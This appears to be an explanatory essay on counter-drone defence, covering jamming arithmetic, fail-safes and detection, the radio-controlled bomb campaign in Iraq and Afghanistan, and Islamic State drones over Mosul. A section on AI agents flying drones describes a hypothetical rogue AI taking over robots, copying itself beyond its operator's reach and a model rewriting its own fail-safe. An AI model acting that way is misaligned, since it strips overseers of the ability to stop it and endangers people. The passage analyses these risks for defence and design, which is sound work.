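# Counter-drone defence and what it teaches about stopping AI agents that control drones

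## How a drone is controlled, how it is stopped, and where an AI agent fits in

Counter-drone defence, or counter-UAS, is everything that armed forces, police and site guards use to detect, track, identify and stop an unwanted drone. UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, meaning the aircraft and whatever controls it from the ground. The field grew quickly. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found a dozen purpose-built products on sale in 2015. Less than five years later, Holland Michel (2019) counted 537 in *Counter-Drone Systems*, a survey for Bard College. The survey also quoted the head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency as saying that the threat changed every three to six months.

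Of 362 products that could stop a drone, 259 used some form of jamming to disrupt its radio signals. That made sense when nearly every drone had a human pilot controlling it over a radio link. An AI agent, meaning a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over many steps with little human direction, can now replace the pilot, and in principle it can run on the drone itself. How much of the existing defence still works against such a drone depends on what is on the aircraft, what is on the ground and what links connect them.

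### The parts of a small drone

The airframe is the body with its motors, propellers and battery. Multicopters, which have several rotors, take off vertically and hover. Fixed-wing drones look like model aeroplanes and cannot hover, but they fly longer and faster. The autopilot is a small computer on the airframe whose software holds the aircraft steady and carries out commands such as taking off or flying to a point on the map. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the beginner's guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the minimum sensors the software needs: a gyroscope and an accelerometer to sense motion, a compass, and a barometer for height. The software also needs the drone's position to fly anywhere automatically, usually from GPS or another satellite navigation system.

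The control link carries commands to the drone and usually video back. It is most often a radio link, but it can also use a mobile network, a satellite or a cable. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a short guide from March 2026, describes mobile-network and fibre links as increasingly common. The pilot uses a hand-held controller or a ground control station, typically a laptop that shows the drone on a map and lets the pilot draw a route for it. Some drones also carry a second, more powerful computer, called a companion computer, for work such as recognising objects in the camera picture. It can send commands to the autopilot, much as the ground station does.

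The autopilot keeps the aircraft in the air, and the pilot decides where it goes. If the pilot's signal is lost, the drone follows its fail-safe, a response the owner chose in advance. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the options as holding position, returning to the launch point, landing, cutting the motors, or doing nothing. The owner can also exempt certain kinds of flight, such as a pre-planned mission, so that they continue without the signal. Other events can trigger fail-safes too, including a low battery, a lost position, or the crossing of a geofence, which is a boundary in software that the drone is not allowed to cross. According to the newer PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the more severe action takes priority when two fail-safes are triggered together, so if one is to return and the other is to land, the drone lands.

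Manufacturers include these functions to prevent accidents, but counter-drone defence relies heavily on them. A jammer only cuts the link, and the drone then does whatever its owner configured it to do. Most consumer drones land or fly home, which is why jamming has a good reputation against them. It is much less effective against a drone whose owner expects jamming.

### Finding the drone

A defender has four jobs: detect that something is in the air, track where it is going, identify what it is and whose, and stop it. Military writers divide the work further. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, for example, adds a check afterwards on whether the shot worked. The defender has little time to do all this. In Holland Michel's example, a security team can identify a drone at 750 metres, and the drone is approaching a crowd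 at 15 metres per second, so the team has under 50 seconds to decide. A racing drone at 100 miles an hour would leave about 17 seconds.

Ordinary air defences do badly against drones because they were designed for fast, high-flying jets. In July 2016 a simple fixed-wing drone crossed from Syria into Israeli airspace and survived two Patriot missiles and an attack by a fighter jet. Size is part of the problem, because small drones reflect relatively little radar energy, while a large military drone shows up about as well as a non-stealth fighter, according to *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components* from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated research centre.

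Radar sends out radio pulses and measures what comes back. It works at night, follows several targets at once and gives an accurate position, so most serious systems include it. It can miss drones that are very small or very low, and it confuses them with birds. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a technical note from the US aviation regulator, warns airports that radar has particular difficulty with a drone that hovers or moves straight up and down. In a war, a radar's pulses also give away its position.

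Radio detectors pick up a drone's control link without transmitting anything themselves, and match it against a library of known drones. A good system can locate the pilot as well as the aircraft. At the 2019 Super Bowl, a federal team usually just found the pilot and asked them to stop flying. Radio detection can't find a drone that sends no radio signals, such as one on a pre-programmed route or one steered through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. It also misses models that are not yet in the library, and interference makes it less reliable in cities.

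Microphones recognise drone motors by matching their sound against a library, but they have a short range and work poorly in noisy places. Cameras, both ordinary and infrared, are the best way to see what type of drone it is and whether it is carrying something underneath, but they fail in fog, rain and low sun, and a person or another system has to point them at the right part of the sky. The FAA therefore treats cameras and microphones as a way to confirm what radar or radio detection has found. That approach suits airports better than Ukraine, where, as Pettyjohn and Campbell describe, microphones on mobile-phone masts track the loud engines of Shahed one-way attack drones (drones that destroy themselves on their targets) across the country.

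Identification is the weakest of the four steps. The FAA states that detection systems cannot determine intent. According to one official, the Super Bowl team was seconds away from acting against a drone that turned out to belong to an authorised film crew. A radar echo or a motor's sound also cannot show whether a person or a program is flying the drone.

### The arithmetic of jamming

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in stronger noise so that the receiver cannot read it. What counts is how the two signals compare when they arrive. In open air a signal thins out with the square of the distance: twice as far away, a quarter as strong. A lecture for cadets, the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, writes out the power that a receiver gets from a radio and from a jammer and divides one by the other. The wavelength and the receiver's own antenna appear in both expressions and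 cancel. If the controller and the jammer also have equally good antennas, what remains is

J/S = (Pj / Pt) × (dt / dj)²

Here J is the power of the jammer's signal at the drone's receiver, and S is the power of the pilot's signal at the same point. The jammer transmits at power Pj, and the pilot's controller at power Pt. The jammer is at distance dj from the drone, and the controller is at distance dt.

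If a pilot 2 km from a drone uses a 0.1-watt controller, a 10-watt jammer 500 metres from the drone transmits 100 times as much power. Being four times closer makes the jammer's signal another 16 times stronger at the drone, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is 1,600. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A ratio of 1,600 is about 32 dB, and 0 dB means the two signals arrive equally strong.

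Suppose the link fails as soon as the jammer's signal is stronger than the pilot's. With the pilot still 2 km from the drone, this 10-watt jammer breaks the link whenever the drone is within 20 km of the jammer. A link that tolerates 20 dB of jamming, meaning noise 100 times stronger than the signal, fails only within 2 km. The jammer then covers a hundredth of the area and would need 1,000 watts to reach 20 km again.

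Tolerance of this kind is ordinary engineering. Frequency hopping moves the signal around the radio spectrum in a sequence both ends know, and a jammer has to be on the same frequency to do any harm. Spread-spectrum radio, which GPS uses, transmits each message across a wide band using a code. The receiver uses the same code to reassemble the message, and this also spreads out the noise. Some consumer drones hop frequencies as standard because their makers wanted a link that stays reliable in neighbourhoods with many other radio signals.

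The pilot's distance from the drone matters as much as the jammer's. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, in the *Journal of Electromagnetic Dominance* (JED), says jamming crews neglect this. In its worked example, two radios near the ground, with a jammer 4 km from one of them, can still communicate if they are within about 2.5 km of each other. With the jammer at 3 km, they must be within about 1.9 km. When radios are close enough to communicate despite jamming, electronic-warfare officers call it burn-through. A crew that does not account for it may report a link as broken when it is still working.

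The free-space formula also overstates the jammer's effectiveness at long range. Close to the ground, power falls off with roughly the fourth power of distance, and JED uses a formula that reflects this. With the jammer's antenna at the same height as the pilot's, that formula cuts the 20 km in the example above to about 6.3 km, even with no hills or buildings in the way. Holland Michel puts the range of many real jammers at a few hundred metres. The textbook *EW 102* points out that the receiver for a drone's video is at the ground station, so a jammer has to overpower the signal there to cut off the pilot's view, and the station may be kilometres from the drone.

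### Other ways to stop it

Jamming the satellite signal instead of the control link usually makes a drone hover, land or go home if it has no other way to navigate. Spoofing feeds the drone false navigation or control signals that it accepts as real. False navigation signals send it off course, while false control signals let the defender take over by imitating the pilot's equipment and land the drone intact. A manufacturer quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS* says its pilots can land the aircraft safely and then examine it. This is the most desirable outcome when a drone is over a crowd, but also the hardest to achieve, because the defender has to know how the particular link works and protections on the link can prevent takeover. Michael Balazs of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, told The Cipher Brief that takeover offers "incredible options if you can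 get in", but that there is usually very little time to do it. Interfering with satellite navigation can also affect airliners, which use it too.

The remaining methods target the aircraft itself and don't rely on its signals. This makes them increasingly important, but each has its own shortcomings.

Nets stop a drone by tangling its rotors. In a competition run by MITRE, a shoulder-fired net gun stopped every drone its crew aimed at, but only at short range, when the drone may already be too close. Fixed nets over roads and buildings are cheap. David Hambling, writing in 2025 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that pilots in Ukraine slip small drones through the gaps, and that one drone can tear a hole for the next to fly through.

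Guns are plentiful and their ammunition is cheap, but a small drone is hard to hit when it dodges. Hambling found few reports of soldiers successfully using shotguns from the ground. Lasers burn through the airframe or, at lower power, blind the camera. The beam has to stay on one spot of one drone for some time before it can move to the next, and dust, humidity and bad weather weaken it. High-power microwaves damage the electronics of everything in front of them, and Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the only technology that appears able to stop a large swarm of small drones at once. However, their range is a few kilometres at best, they can also damage friendly electronics, and if the weapon fails there is no time for a second attempt.

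Interceptor drones find other drones and bring them down by ramming them, netting them or exploding beside them. They can wait in the air for an attack, but they need good sensors and must be faster than their targets. They cost less than missiles, which is a large part of their appeal in Ukraine. All these physical methods share a problem away from the battlefield, where a stopped drone may fall on people.

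Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that no single method stops every drone, so defenders need several in layers. They are surely right, but the layers are not interchangeable, because jamming and takeover act on the drone's connections, while a net or a gun acts on the aircraft itself, whoever or whatever is controlling it.

### An AI agent in the pilot's place

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built a system at the University of California, Irvine, that lets a language model command a drone. It uses MAVLink, the standard set of messages by which ground stations command most open-source drones. The program sends the model the operator's request and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command, and the program passes it to the aircraft and sends back the result. This repeats until the model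 marks the mission complete. An order to fly to a certain point reaches the autopilot as the same message whether a person or a model chose it.

What matters for stopping the drone is where the model runs and whether it needs a link. There are four arrangements.

1. A human pilot flies the drone over a link. This is the case for which most counter-drone equipment exists. Jamming deprives the drone of its pilot, and the fail-safe decides the rest.

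2. An AI model in a data centre flies the drone over a link. There is now more to cut: the connection between the data centre and the equipment that talks to the drone, the last stretch to the aircraft, and the model itself, which whoever runs the data centre can switch off. Speed is a different matter. A drone can go on with orders that it already has, and in one of Ramos Silva and Burke's trials a mission carried on through a four-minute disconnection of the program that had ordered it.

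3. A model on the drone flies it, and a link lets people watch, redirect or recall it. The link is a convenience here and the drone can manage without it. Some attack drones in Ukraine already do a narrow version of this with on-board targeting, software that steers the drone to a chosen target after the control link is lost.

4. A model on the drone flies it with no link at all. There is nothing to jam except satellite navigation, if the drone uses it, and nothing for radio detection to hear. The drone's own side cannot call it back either.

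The fourth arrangement is older than AI agents. A drone that follows a list of map points needs no pilot, and, as Levi Maxey wrote in The Cipher Brief, it will continue its journey if somebody jams the control link. A model adds the ability to change the plan on the way, but for now weight makes this harder. Ramos Silva and Burke put the reasoning in the cloud because a small aircraft can carry and power only so much computing hardware. The same constraint pushes the most capable models towards the second arrangement. This engineering limit will loosen as chips and small models improve.

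Jamming can also move a drone from the third arrangement to the fourth in flight, if its model is free to carry on. That depends on where the fail-safe sits. If the autopilot lands the aircraft whenever the link drops, under a rule the model cannot alter, the people on the ground have an independent stop, meaning a way to halt a machine without going through the software being halted. If the model can rewrite the rule, or if the rule is only an instruction to the model, the stop works only if the model complies.

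### Misuse and rogue agents

A drone controlled by an AI agent can become dangerous through misuse, when a person directs the agent to do harm, or because the agent goes rogue and acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the RAND research institute, covers both. Its misusers range from a lone criminal who has a drone stalk somebody, through organised groups, to hostile states that hijack thousands of robots. Its rogue agent is a misaligned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can, which might exploit a flaw common to many robots and take them over. The distinction between misuse and rogue action is useful even though the paper describes scenarios rather than incidents and its estimates of damage are judgements.

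The main difference between a misuser and a rogue agent is who is on the defender's side. A misuser owns the drone or has stolen it, has chosen one of the four arrangements with the defences in mind, has set the fail-safe to suit, and will not cooperate. With a rogue agent, the lawful operator wants the drone stopped as much as anyone does. That operator may hold the passwords, pay for the data centre and know where the drone is, and can prepare an independent stop in advance. These advantages shrink if the agent has copied itself to computers the operator does not control, or has taken over other people's drones, as in the RAND scenario. Even then, the owners of those drones would be willing to help, unlike a misuser.

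The categories can overlap. Somebody may send an agent out to do harm and then lose control of it, so that even the culprit cannot call it off. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who can act earlier, at the data centre, the network or the factory, but little to a guard with a drone 750 metres away, who sees the same radar track and uses the same net in either case.

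## Radio-controlled bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2002 to 2011

In the war on terror, American and allied forces fought their first long contest over a control link years before small drones became common on the battlefield. Insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq hid bombs beside roads and set them off by radio when a vehicle passed. Soldiers call any home-made bomb an improvised explosive device, or IED. Like a piloted drone, a radio-controlled IED is vulnerable because its receiver has to pick up a command, and the jamming formula for drones applies to it unchanged.

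Radio control let bombers wait at a safe distance and set off the explosion under a specific target, according to the 2016 report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. They used triggers from ordinary shops: doorbells, car alarms and radio-controlled toys, and later cordless and mobile phones.

### Acorn, Warlock and the changes of frequency

When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its troops had only a few short-range jammers, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, a summary of a 2011 article by Noah Shachtman in the magazine Wired. The Navy had better jammers in storage, which it had secretly developed to protect ships in foreign ports after a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut in 1983. By 2002 it had retired them as obsolete. Dayton (2009), in *Risk of Using Past to Predict Future*, a master's thesis at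 the Naval Postgraduate School, draws largely on Rick Atkinson's 2007 Washington Post series to describe how Navy specialists in Maryland then reworked the old design against a radio trigger that was spreading in Afghanistan. The new jammer, Acorn, arrived there in November 2002. It blanketed a set of frequencies with noise, but the bombers soon moved to others.

The Army also adapted Shortstop, a jammer designed in 1990 that made incoming artillery shells explode too early by fooling their fuses. Engineers turned it into Warlock Green, a vehicle-mounted jammer that began shipping in March 2003, the month of the invasion of Iraq. Warlock Red, a model for low-powered triggers, followed in the summer of 2004. StrategyPage (2005), a military news website, put the price of a Red at $10,000 and a Green at $50,000. Bombers found ways round these as well, and a defence executive told Shachtman that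 the bombers had outpaced every countermeasure, especially the Warlock.

The radio-controlled bomb became the standard weapon in Iraq. According to the Iraq Inquiry, British military intelligence attributed around 50 percent of bomb incidents to it in September 2003. The inquiry's *Military equipment (post-conflict)* records a share of around 75 percent a year later, when bombs of all kinds were causing three-quarters of casualties. Bombs had wounded some 2,000 American troops in Iraq by May 2004. The Wilson Quarterly reports more than 7,700 American casualties by May 2005 and roughly twice that by the end of 2006.

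The bombers could adapt faster than the Americans. They could change frequency by using a different gadget from the market, while the Americans had to recover a bomb, work out how it received its signal, and reprogram thousands of jammers. By early 2006 analysts in Baghdad kept a list of every frequency that insurgents had used, which they called the Mother of All Spreadsheets, and matched it against the 14 types of jammer then in use. Engineers in New Jersey and Maryland used the list to produce new jammer settings, which they sent to Iraq. Dayton reports that each round took weeks, and that the analysts were adding new devices to the list in the meantime.

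### The CREW jammers

The later jammers were collectively called CREW, for Counter Radio-Controlled IED Electronic Warfare, a name the military also used for the Warlocks. The main technical change was a move from active to reactive jamming. An active jammer transmits constantly on a preset list of frequencies. A reactive jammer scans the spectrum and transmits only when it detects a suspicious signal, so it can monitor many more frequencies with the same power. Because it has to detect a signal before jamming it, it may respond too late in a busy city, or be unable to respond to every signal it picks up.

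The best-known reactive model was the Duke, which the Army began sending to the field in November 2005 to replace the Warlocks. The Marines adopted a programmable jammer, the Chameleon, the same month. By about 2007 American forces had more than 30,000 jammers of all types.

Jamming the bombs was expensive. *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq* (Wilson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, put American spending on jammers since 2003 at $378 million. Britain, with a much smaller force, had committed over £100 million to one jammer programme by October 2004 and still did not have enough jammers for all its troops in southern Iraq. By 2008 a new CREW vehicle jammer cost about $77,000, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2008). At that price 30,000 would cost about $2.3 billion, though many of the jammers in use were older, cheaper models. *The Enduring IED Problem* (Tranchemontagne,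 2016), a retired Navy bomb-disposal officer's review of the campaign, estimated that the bombs cost a few dollars each.

### Choosing what to jam

A jammer has limited power, so someone has to choose which channels to jam. One common method was to cover the triggers used in recent attacks. Dayton, an Army major, wrote his thesis on whether this was wise. He modelled the contest as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks a trigger, and the defender divides a fixed amount of power among the channels. The bomb does no damage if the defender has covered every channel its trigger uses, and otherwise does the full damage for its type.

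Suppose, in a smaller example, that a jammer can block only one of two triggers: A, which does 1 unit of damage, or B, which does 1.5. If the jammer always blocks B, the attacker will use A, and if it always blocks A, the attacker will use B. The defender does best by varying the setting at random. If the jammer blocks B with probability p and A otherwise, the average damage is p when the attacker uses A and 1.5 × (1 − p) when the attacker uses B. These are equal when p is 0.6, and the average damage is then 0.6 whichever trigger the attacker chooses. This is the lowest ceiling on average damage that the defender can guarantee, and it is called the value of the game. The attacker's best mixture is to use A, the weaker trigger, 60 percent of the time.

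Suppose the defender relies on past attacks instead, and eight out of ten happened to involve A. The defender sets the jammer to block A permanently and expects an average damage of 0.3, because only two attacks in ten seem likely to get through. If the attacker keeps to the 60–40 mixture, the true average is 0.6. If the attacker notices and switches entirely to B, the average is 1.5.

Dayton's model had 15 triggers, 21 channels and a jammer with about two-thirds of the power needed to block everything. The value of the game was 0.463. In his simulations, a defender who had seen ten attacks expected average damage of 0.085 but suffered 0.592. After 160 attacks, the defender expected 0.378 and suffered 0.470. More data therefore helps a great deal, provided the attacker keeps behaving the same way. Dayton warns that an intelligent attacker might not. Insurgents could use one weak trigger for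 two months, wait for the defender to reset its jammers, and then switch to a more damaging one.

The figures are weak evidence because Dayton mocked up the data from public sources. A more serious limitation is that every weapon in the model has a radio. If the attacker in the two-trigger example also had a pressure plate that did 0.8 units of damage, the attacker would use it every time, because the best jamming holds radio bombs to 0.6. Even a perfect jammer cannot reduce the damage below what the attacker can do with the best weapon that has no radio.

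### Jammers that got in the way

With so many transmitters on the roads, American forces began to jam their own signals. Some jammers blocked others, and jammers sometimes locked onto other American electronic systems. Wilson describes soldiers who had to switch off their jammer to use their radios, which gave insurgents an opening. Interference could also cut the control links of drones far from their base. The Pentagon was setting up a coordination cell to resolve such conflicts. No regulator controlled the airwaves in either country.

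The war had wrecked much of Iraq's telephone network, leaving few landlines, so civilians relied on mobile phones. Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007) pointed out that insurgents used the same communications infrastructure as everybody else, and the U.S. Army's *Rethinking IED Strategies* adds that a trigger signal looks no different from the harmless traffic around it. A jammer that blocks phone triggers will therefore also block the phones of people nearby. A defender can accept that for the minute a convoy takes to pass, but would find it much harder to accept for a whole city.

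### Wires and pressure plates

In October 2004 British intelligence analysts reported that command wires, which run from the bomb to a person who sets it off by hand, were still fairly uncommon but growing in number and sophistication. They considered this a "concerted attempt" to counter jamming and predicted more of it as jammers improved. They also expected bombs that combined a radio switch with a heat sensor. Such a bomb needs radio for only part of the triggering, much as a drone with on-board targeting needs its pilot only until the last stretch of its flight.

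Radio-controlled bombs in Iraq declined from mid-2006 through 2008. Dayton puts their share at 10 percent of all bombs, a figure he takes from Atkinson's 2007 series. The British and American figures may not cover the same areas or count the same incidents, but a fall from 75 percent to 10 percent is too large for those differences to explain. Dayton also writes that radio-controlled bombs still caused most American bomb casualties. He gives no breakdown, but if he is right, the remaining radio-controlled bombs were far deadlier than other bombs.

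Bombers who switched from radio to a command wire could still choose the moment and the victim, but they had to stay within the wire's length, and anyone who found the wire could follow it to them. Drone pilots in Ukraine later accepted a similar trade-off when they replaced radio with fibre-optic cable.

A pressure plate involves the opposite trade-off. The bomber doesn't have to be nearby or watching when the bomb goes off. But it goes off under whoever reaches it first, who may be a farmer or someone on the bomber's own side. The bomber can't save it for a more valuable vehicle, and nobody can disarm it without going back to it. Tranchemontagne adds that every forced redesign puts bomb makers at risk, because new designs are less reliable and even experienced bomb makers die from their own mistakes. Jamming was therefore of some use even when it only drove insurgents to another trigger.

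Jamming might be less useful against an AI agent. Bombers in Iraq who switched from radio control to pressure plates could no longer choose when to strike or whom, because a pressure plate cannot distinguish between targets. A capable model on board a drone could still make those choices without a link, so its owner would keep most of the control those bombers lost.

### Why bombings fell in Iraq and rose in Afghanistan

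Bomb incidents in Iraq peaked at more than 2,500 a month in mid-2007 and fell to about 500 a month by August 2008. Jammers are one possible explanation. StrategyPage argued in their favour that something must have been defeating the bombs, because insurgents were planting nearly 40 for every American they killed. Armour or searches could equally explain that ratio. Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, who led the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation, said in August 2008 that troops found and cleared about half of all bombs in Iraq before they could do damage.

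The timing also counts against jammers as the main cause of the fall. Radio-controlled bombs declined from mid-2006, while the total number of bombs kept rising for another year. If radio-controlled bombs made up only about a tenth of the total by 2007, eliminating them all would have cut it by about a tenth, but it fell by about four-fifths. Insurgents must also have been planting far fewer bombs triggered by wires or pressure plates, which jammers don't affect.

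In *Various Factors Reduce Roadside Bomb Attacks, General Says*, Gilmore (2008) reported for the American Forces Press Service that Metz himself credited the fall in attacks to a combination of the surge of American troops, the counter-bomb programmes, and the Sons of Iraq, Sunni citizen groups who worked with the Americans and told them where bombs were buried. Metz called human intelligence "the coin of the realm". In a paper for the Marine Corps staff college, Walter Carr, a Marine major, attributed the fall in Iraq to politics. Carr called the task of defeating the bomb as a strategic weapon impossible and poorly defined, though he accepted that casualties per attack had come down.

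Other officers favoured attacking the people behind the bombs. A typical cell had five to ten members, including a financier, a bomb maker, somebody to place the bomb and somebody to set it off. By one estimate, there were 169 cells in Iraq in 2007. Task Force ODIN, an Army aviation unit, used aircraft and drones to watch the roads for people planting bombs and sent attack helicopters after them. The military says the task force killed thousands of people, according to a report on LAist, a Los Angeles news site. Jim Cutting, who commanded the unit in 2007 and 2008, saw planting a bomb as the last step in a long process. Tranchemontagne thinks the bomb maker is the person most worth removing, because the skill takes years to acquire and attacks usually fall measurably when a bomb maker is gone.

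Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because they operated in the same months and reinforced one another. Jammers, for example, let troops travel to meet the informants who led them to the cells. Crews often didn't know when a jammer had saved them, so those saved lives are missing from the statistics. Still, jammers most likely changed the kind of bomb insurgents used and made some attacks less deadly, while local allies, extra troops and raids on the cells reduced the number of attacks.

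In Afghanistan, by contrast, monthly incidents rose from about 215 in August 2007 to about 325 a year later, and a record 3,276 bombs killed 172 troops in 2008, according to the Pulitzer Center. In July 2010 bombs injured 378 American troops there, about 15 times as many as in July 2008. Metz attributed the 2008 rise partly to more aggressive operations by American, allied and Afghan forces, which gave the insurgents more targets.

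The bombs were also simpler. *Bigger, Badder IEDs in Afghanistan* (2010), an article on Military.com, reported that most had pressure plates or trip wires and only a few had remote triggers. Because most roads were dirt, insurgents could bury charges deep enough and large enough to destroy the heaviest armoured vehicles. The bombs contained so little metal that detectors had trouble finding them. American commanders wanted to watch the roads with cameras on poles and blimps, as they had in Baghdad, but struggled to get the equipment into the country and keep it running.

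Slower, more local methods did work. Tranchemontagne quotes a handwritten sign at a Marine outpost in Afghanistan that credited tips from local people for 80 percent of the unit's bomb finds, and ranked the Afghan people and Afghan forces ahead of metal detectors, dogs and aircraft. The Pentagon still pursued jamming, and by 2011 it was testing a networked jammer called JCREW, which it intended to use against drones and satellite signals as well as bombs.

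## Islamic State drones over Mosul, 2016 and 2017

In October 2016, Iraqi forces set out to retake Mosul, Iraq's second city, which the Islamic State had held for more than two years. The jihadist group had no jets to use against the American-led coalition supporting the Iraqis, but it had quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that anyone could order online for a few hundred dollars. A pilot controlled each one over a radio link, so in principle jamming could stop it, as it had stopped radio-controlled bombs a decade earlier.

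### Scouting, directing fire and dropping grenades

The Islamic State first killed with a drone on 2 October 2016, when explosives hidden inside a small drone went off as Kurdish fighters who had recovered it in northern Iraq were inspecting it. The blast killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French commandos, according to Defense Daily. Within months the group was also dropping grenades from quadcopters with a simple home-made release mechanism. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts the peak at between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria in the spring of 2017.

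The drones probably did more harm as lookouts. Pablo Chovil served in Mosul as an American infantry officer in a battalion advising Iraqi troops, and his *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet* (2018) describes how this worked. The Islamic State had blocked streets with abandoned cars and debris to force Iraqi columns into a few narrow routes. A drone pilot watched which route a column took and picked out the command vehicles, tanks and bulldozers. Mortar crews in direct contact with the pilot corrected their aim from what the drone's camera showed. Suicide drivers received directions round the obstacles by radio or mobile phone.

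Two incidents made the Iraqis take the threat seriously. A quadcopter flew over a convoy carrying American advisers, and soon afterwards the convoy came under mortar fire, which missed. A few days later three drones hovered over a command vehicle and dropped munitions that killed and injured several Iraqis. Even so, neither the Iraqis nor the coalition expected much trouble from drones when they planned the assault on the western half of the city in early 2017.

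The Islamic State sent several waves of drones over the Counter-Terrorism Service, Iraq's elite ground force, as it entered the Ghazlani military complex on the edge of west Mosul. Some officers reported more than 30 drones that day. Chovil describes the unit as "operationally petrified". General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, later described a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew, with as many as 12 overhead at once. He said the Iraqi effort "nearly came to a screeching halt".

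These figures are hard to reconcile with the official count. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US and Iraqi forces plan to stop Islamic State drones* reported that American officials had spotted 92 enemy drones in 90 days, or about one a day. Thomas may have counted every flight, including those by aircraft relaunched with fresh batteries, or the official count may have missed most of the drones.

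The casualty figures have a similar gap. The New York Times (2017) reported that drones had killed more than a dozen Iraqi soldiers and wounded more than 50. But a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with drone injuries. If he was roughly right, the count of soldiers left out most of the wounded, many of whom would have been civilians.

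### Why jets and large drones did not help

The quadcopters flew below 2,000 feet, while the coalition's jets and large surveillance drones flew above 15,000. From that height, a quadcopter less than about a foot across was nearly impossible to hit. The jets also seldom responded fast enough to stop the attacks the quadcopters supported, in which a car bomb would come out of a garage, drive four blocks and explode against a halted column.

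The pilot on the ground was a better target, but at first the coalition's way of choosing targets left pilots out. Its advisers worked out where some drones were probably taking off, but they preferred to strike fighters directly engaging Iraqi troops or sites confirmed by several layers of intelligence, and a drone pilot fitted neither category.

That left the soldiers with only their own rifles to use against the drones. A researcher travelling with an Iraqi unit told The Christian Science Monitor that nearly 100 soldiers once opened fire on two hovering drones and brought down one.

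The Iraqis also bought their own quadcopters and connected them to the coalition's air support. Commanders who had relied on grainy pictures taken at high altitude now had much sharper ones at a fraction of the cost. The Islamic State was no longer the only side flying drones at low altitude, though the Iraqi quadcopters did nothing directly to stop its drones.

### The jamming truck and the jamming gun

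The Counter-Terrorism Service asked the coalition for help during the fighting at Ghazlani. American paratroopers had a counter-drone system, the Anti-UAV Defense System, that was designed to stay in one place. They mounted it on the back of an armoured truck and put its operating equipment in a second truck. The next day it stopped the drones harassing the Iraqis, and the advance resumed. From then on the trucks followed close behind the leading Iraqi troops.

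The system covered a cone of sky, and Chovil writes that enemy quadcopters could not operate freely inside it. Jamming made some drones fly back to their pilots, but more often it left them hovering, and Iraqi soldiers shot them down. This was probably because some drones had fail-safes set to return home and others had fail-safes set to hover.

Chovil gives no count of the drones the system stopped, and he is writing about his own division's success. His account is still credible, partly because he is frank about the system's limits. The system worked over a single unit's advance, in a small area with a fairly straight front line. He expected it to be less useful where there was no clear front line, and its two trucks were too bulky to accompany a platoon on patrol.

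A soldier could carry the other jammer, the DroneDefender, made by the American research organisation Battelle. It looks like a rifle with two antennas in place of a barrel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Drone Wars* (2016) gives its range as about 400 yards, and Defense One's *Mosul battle fuels anti-drone development* gives about 400 metres and a beam 30 degrees wide. At that distance the beam would be some 200 metres across, so the soldier would not need to aim precisely. Time was a bigger problem, because a drone flying straight at the soldier at 15 metres per second would cover 400 metres in about 27 seconds, and the soldier had to notice it first. Rassler points out that people in Mosul often could neither see nor hear the drones.

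An officer at a U.S. Army training course in Kuwait in April 2017 praised the gun: "Pull the trigger and it falls out of the sky." Battelle more modestly describes the drone as hovering or flying home. Task & Purpose reported concerns that the company had exaggerated how far the gun could "take command" of a drone. A coalition spokesman confirmed in October 2016 that American forces in the region had the gun, but nobody has published how many drones it stopped in Iraq. By mid-January 2017 the coalition had helped bring down almost a dozen drones by all methods, usually by combining its technical equipment with Iraqi gunfire.

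Physical weapons for stopping drones were not yet ready. In early 2017 the Pentagon invited contractors to the New Mexico desert for the Hard Kill Challenge, a contest that was part of a $700 million crash programme. Ten systems, including four lasers and a drone carrying a large net, had to destroy or disable 30 drones more than 250 yards away. The Pentagon agency in charge told The New York Times that the targets were "very resilient against damage" and that most of the technologies were still immature.

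### Why jamming worked

The drones had little protection against deliberate jamming. A radio link that works despite the ordinary interference in a busy neighbourhood can still fail when an army transmits noise at it from close range.

Position also favoured the defender. A drone watching Iraqi troops had to come close to them, and so to their jammer, while its pilot stayed at a safe distance. If the pilot was 2 km from the drone and the jammer 400 metres from it, distance alone would make the jammer's signal 25 times stronger than the pilot's at the drone, and the jammer's greater power would add to that advantage.

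The pilot also needed the link to correct mortar fire or guide a car bomb, because both tasks require a live view of the target and a drone that has lost contact cannot send video. Jamming therefore ended the mission even when the drone survived. The fail-safes were predictable because the group flew consumer drones and apparently left their factory behaviour largely unchanged.

### Two aircraft against one quadcopter

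In October 2016, some months before the jamming truck reached west Mosul, coalition forces spotted a small Islamic State drone near the city. Two US Air Force aircraft already supporting ground operations were notified, and together they used electronic warfare to jam the drone and bring it down in less than 15 minutes. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James announced it in Washington on 24 October, and Defense Daily dates the event to the week before.

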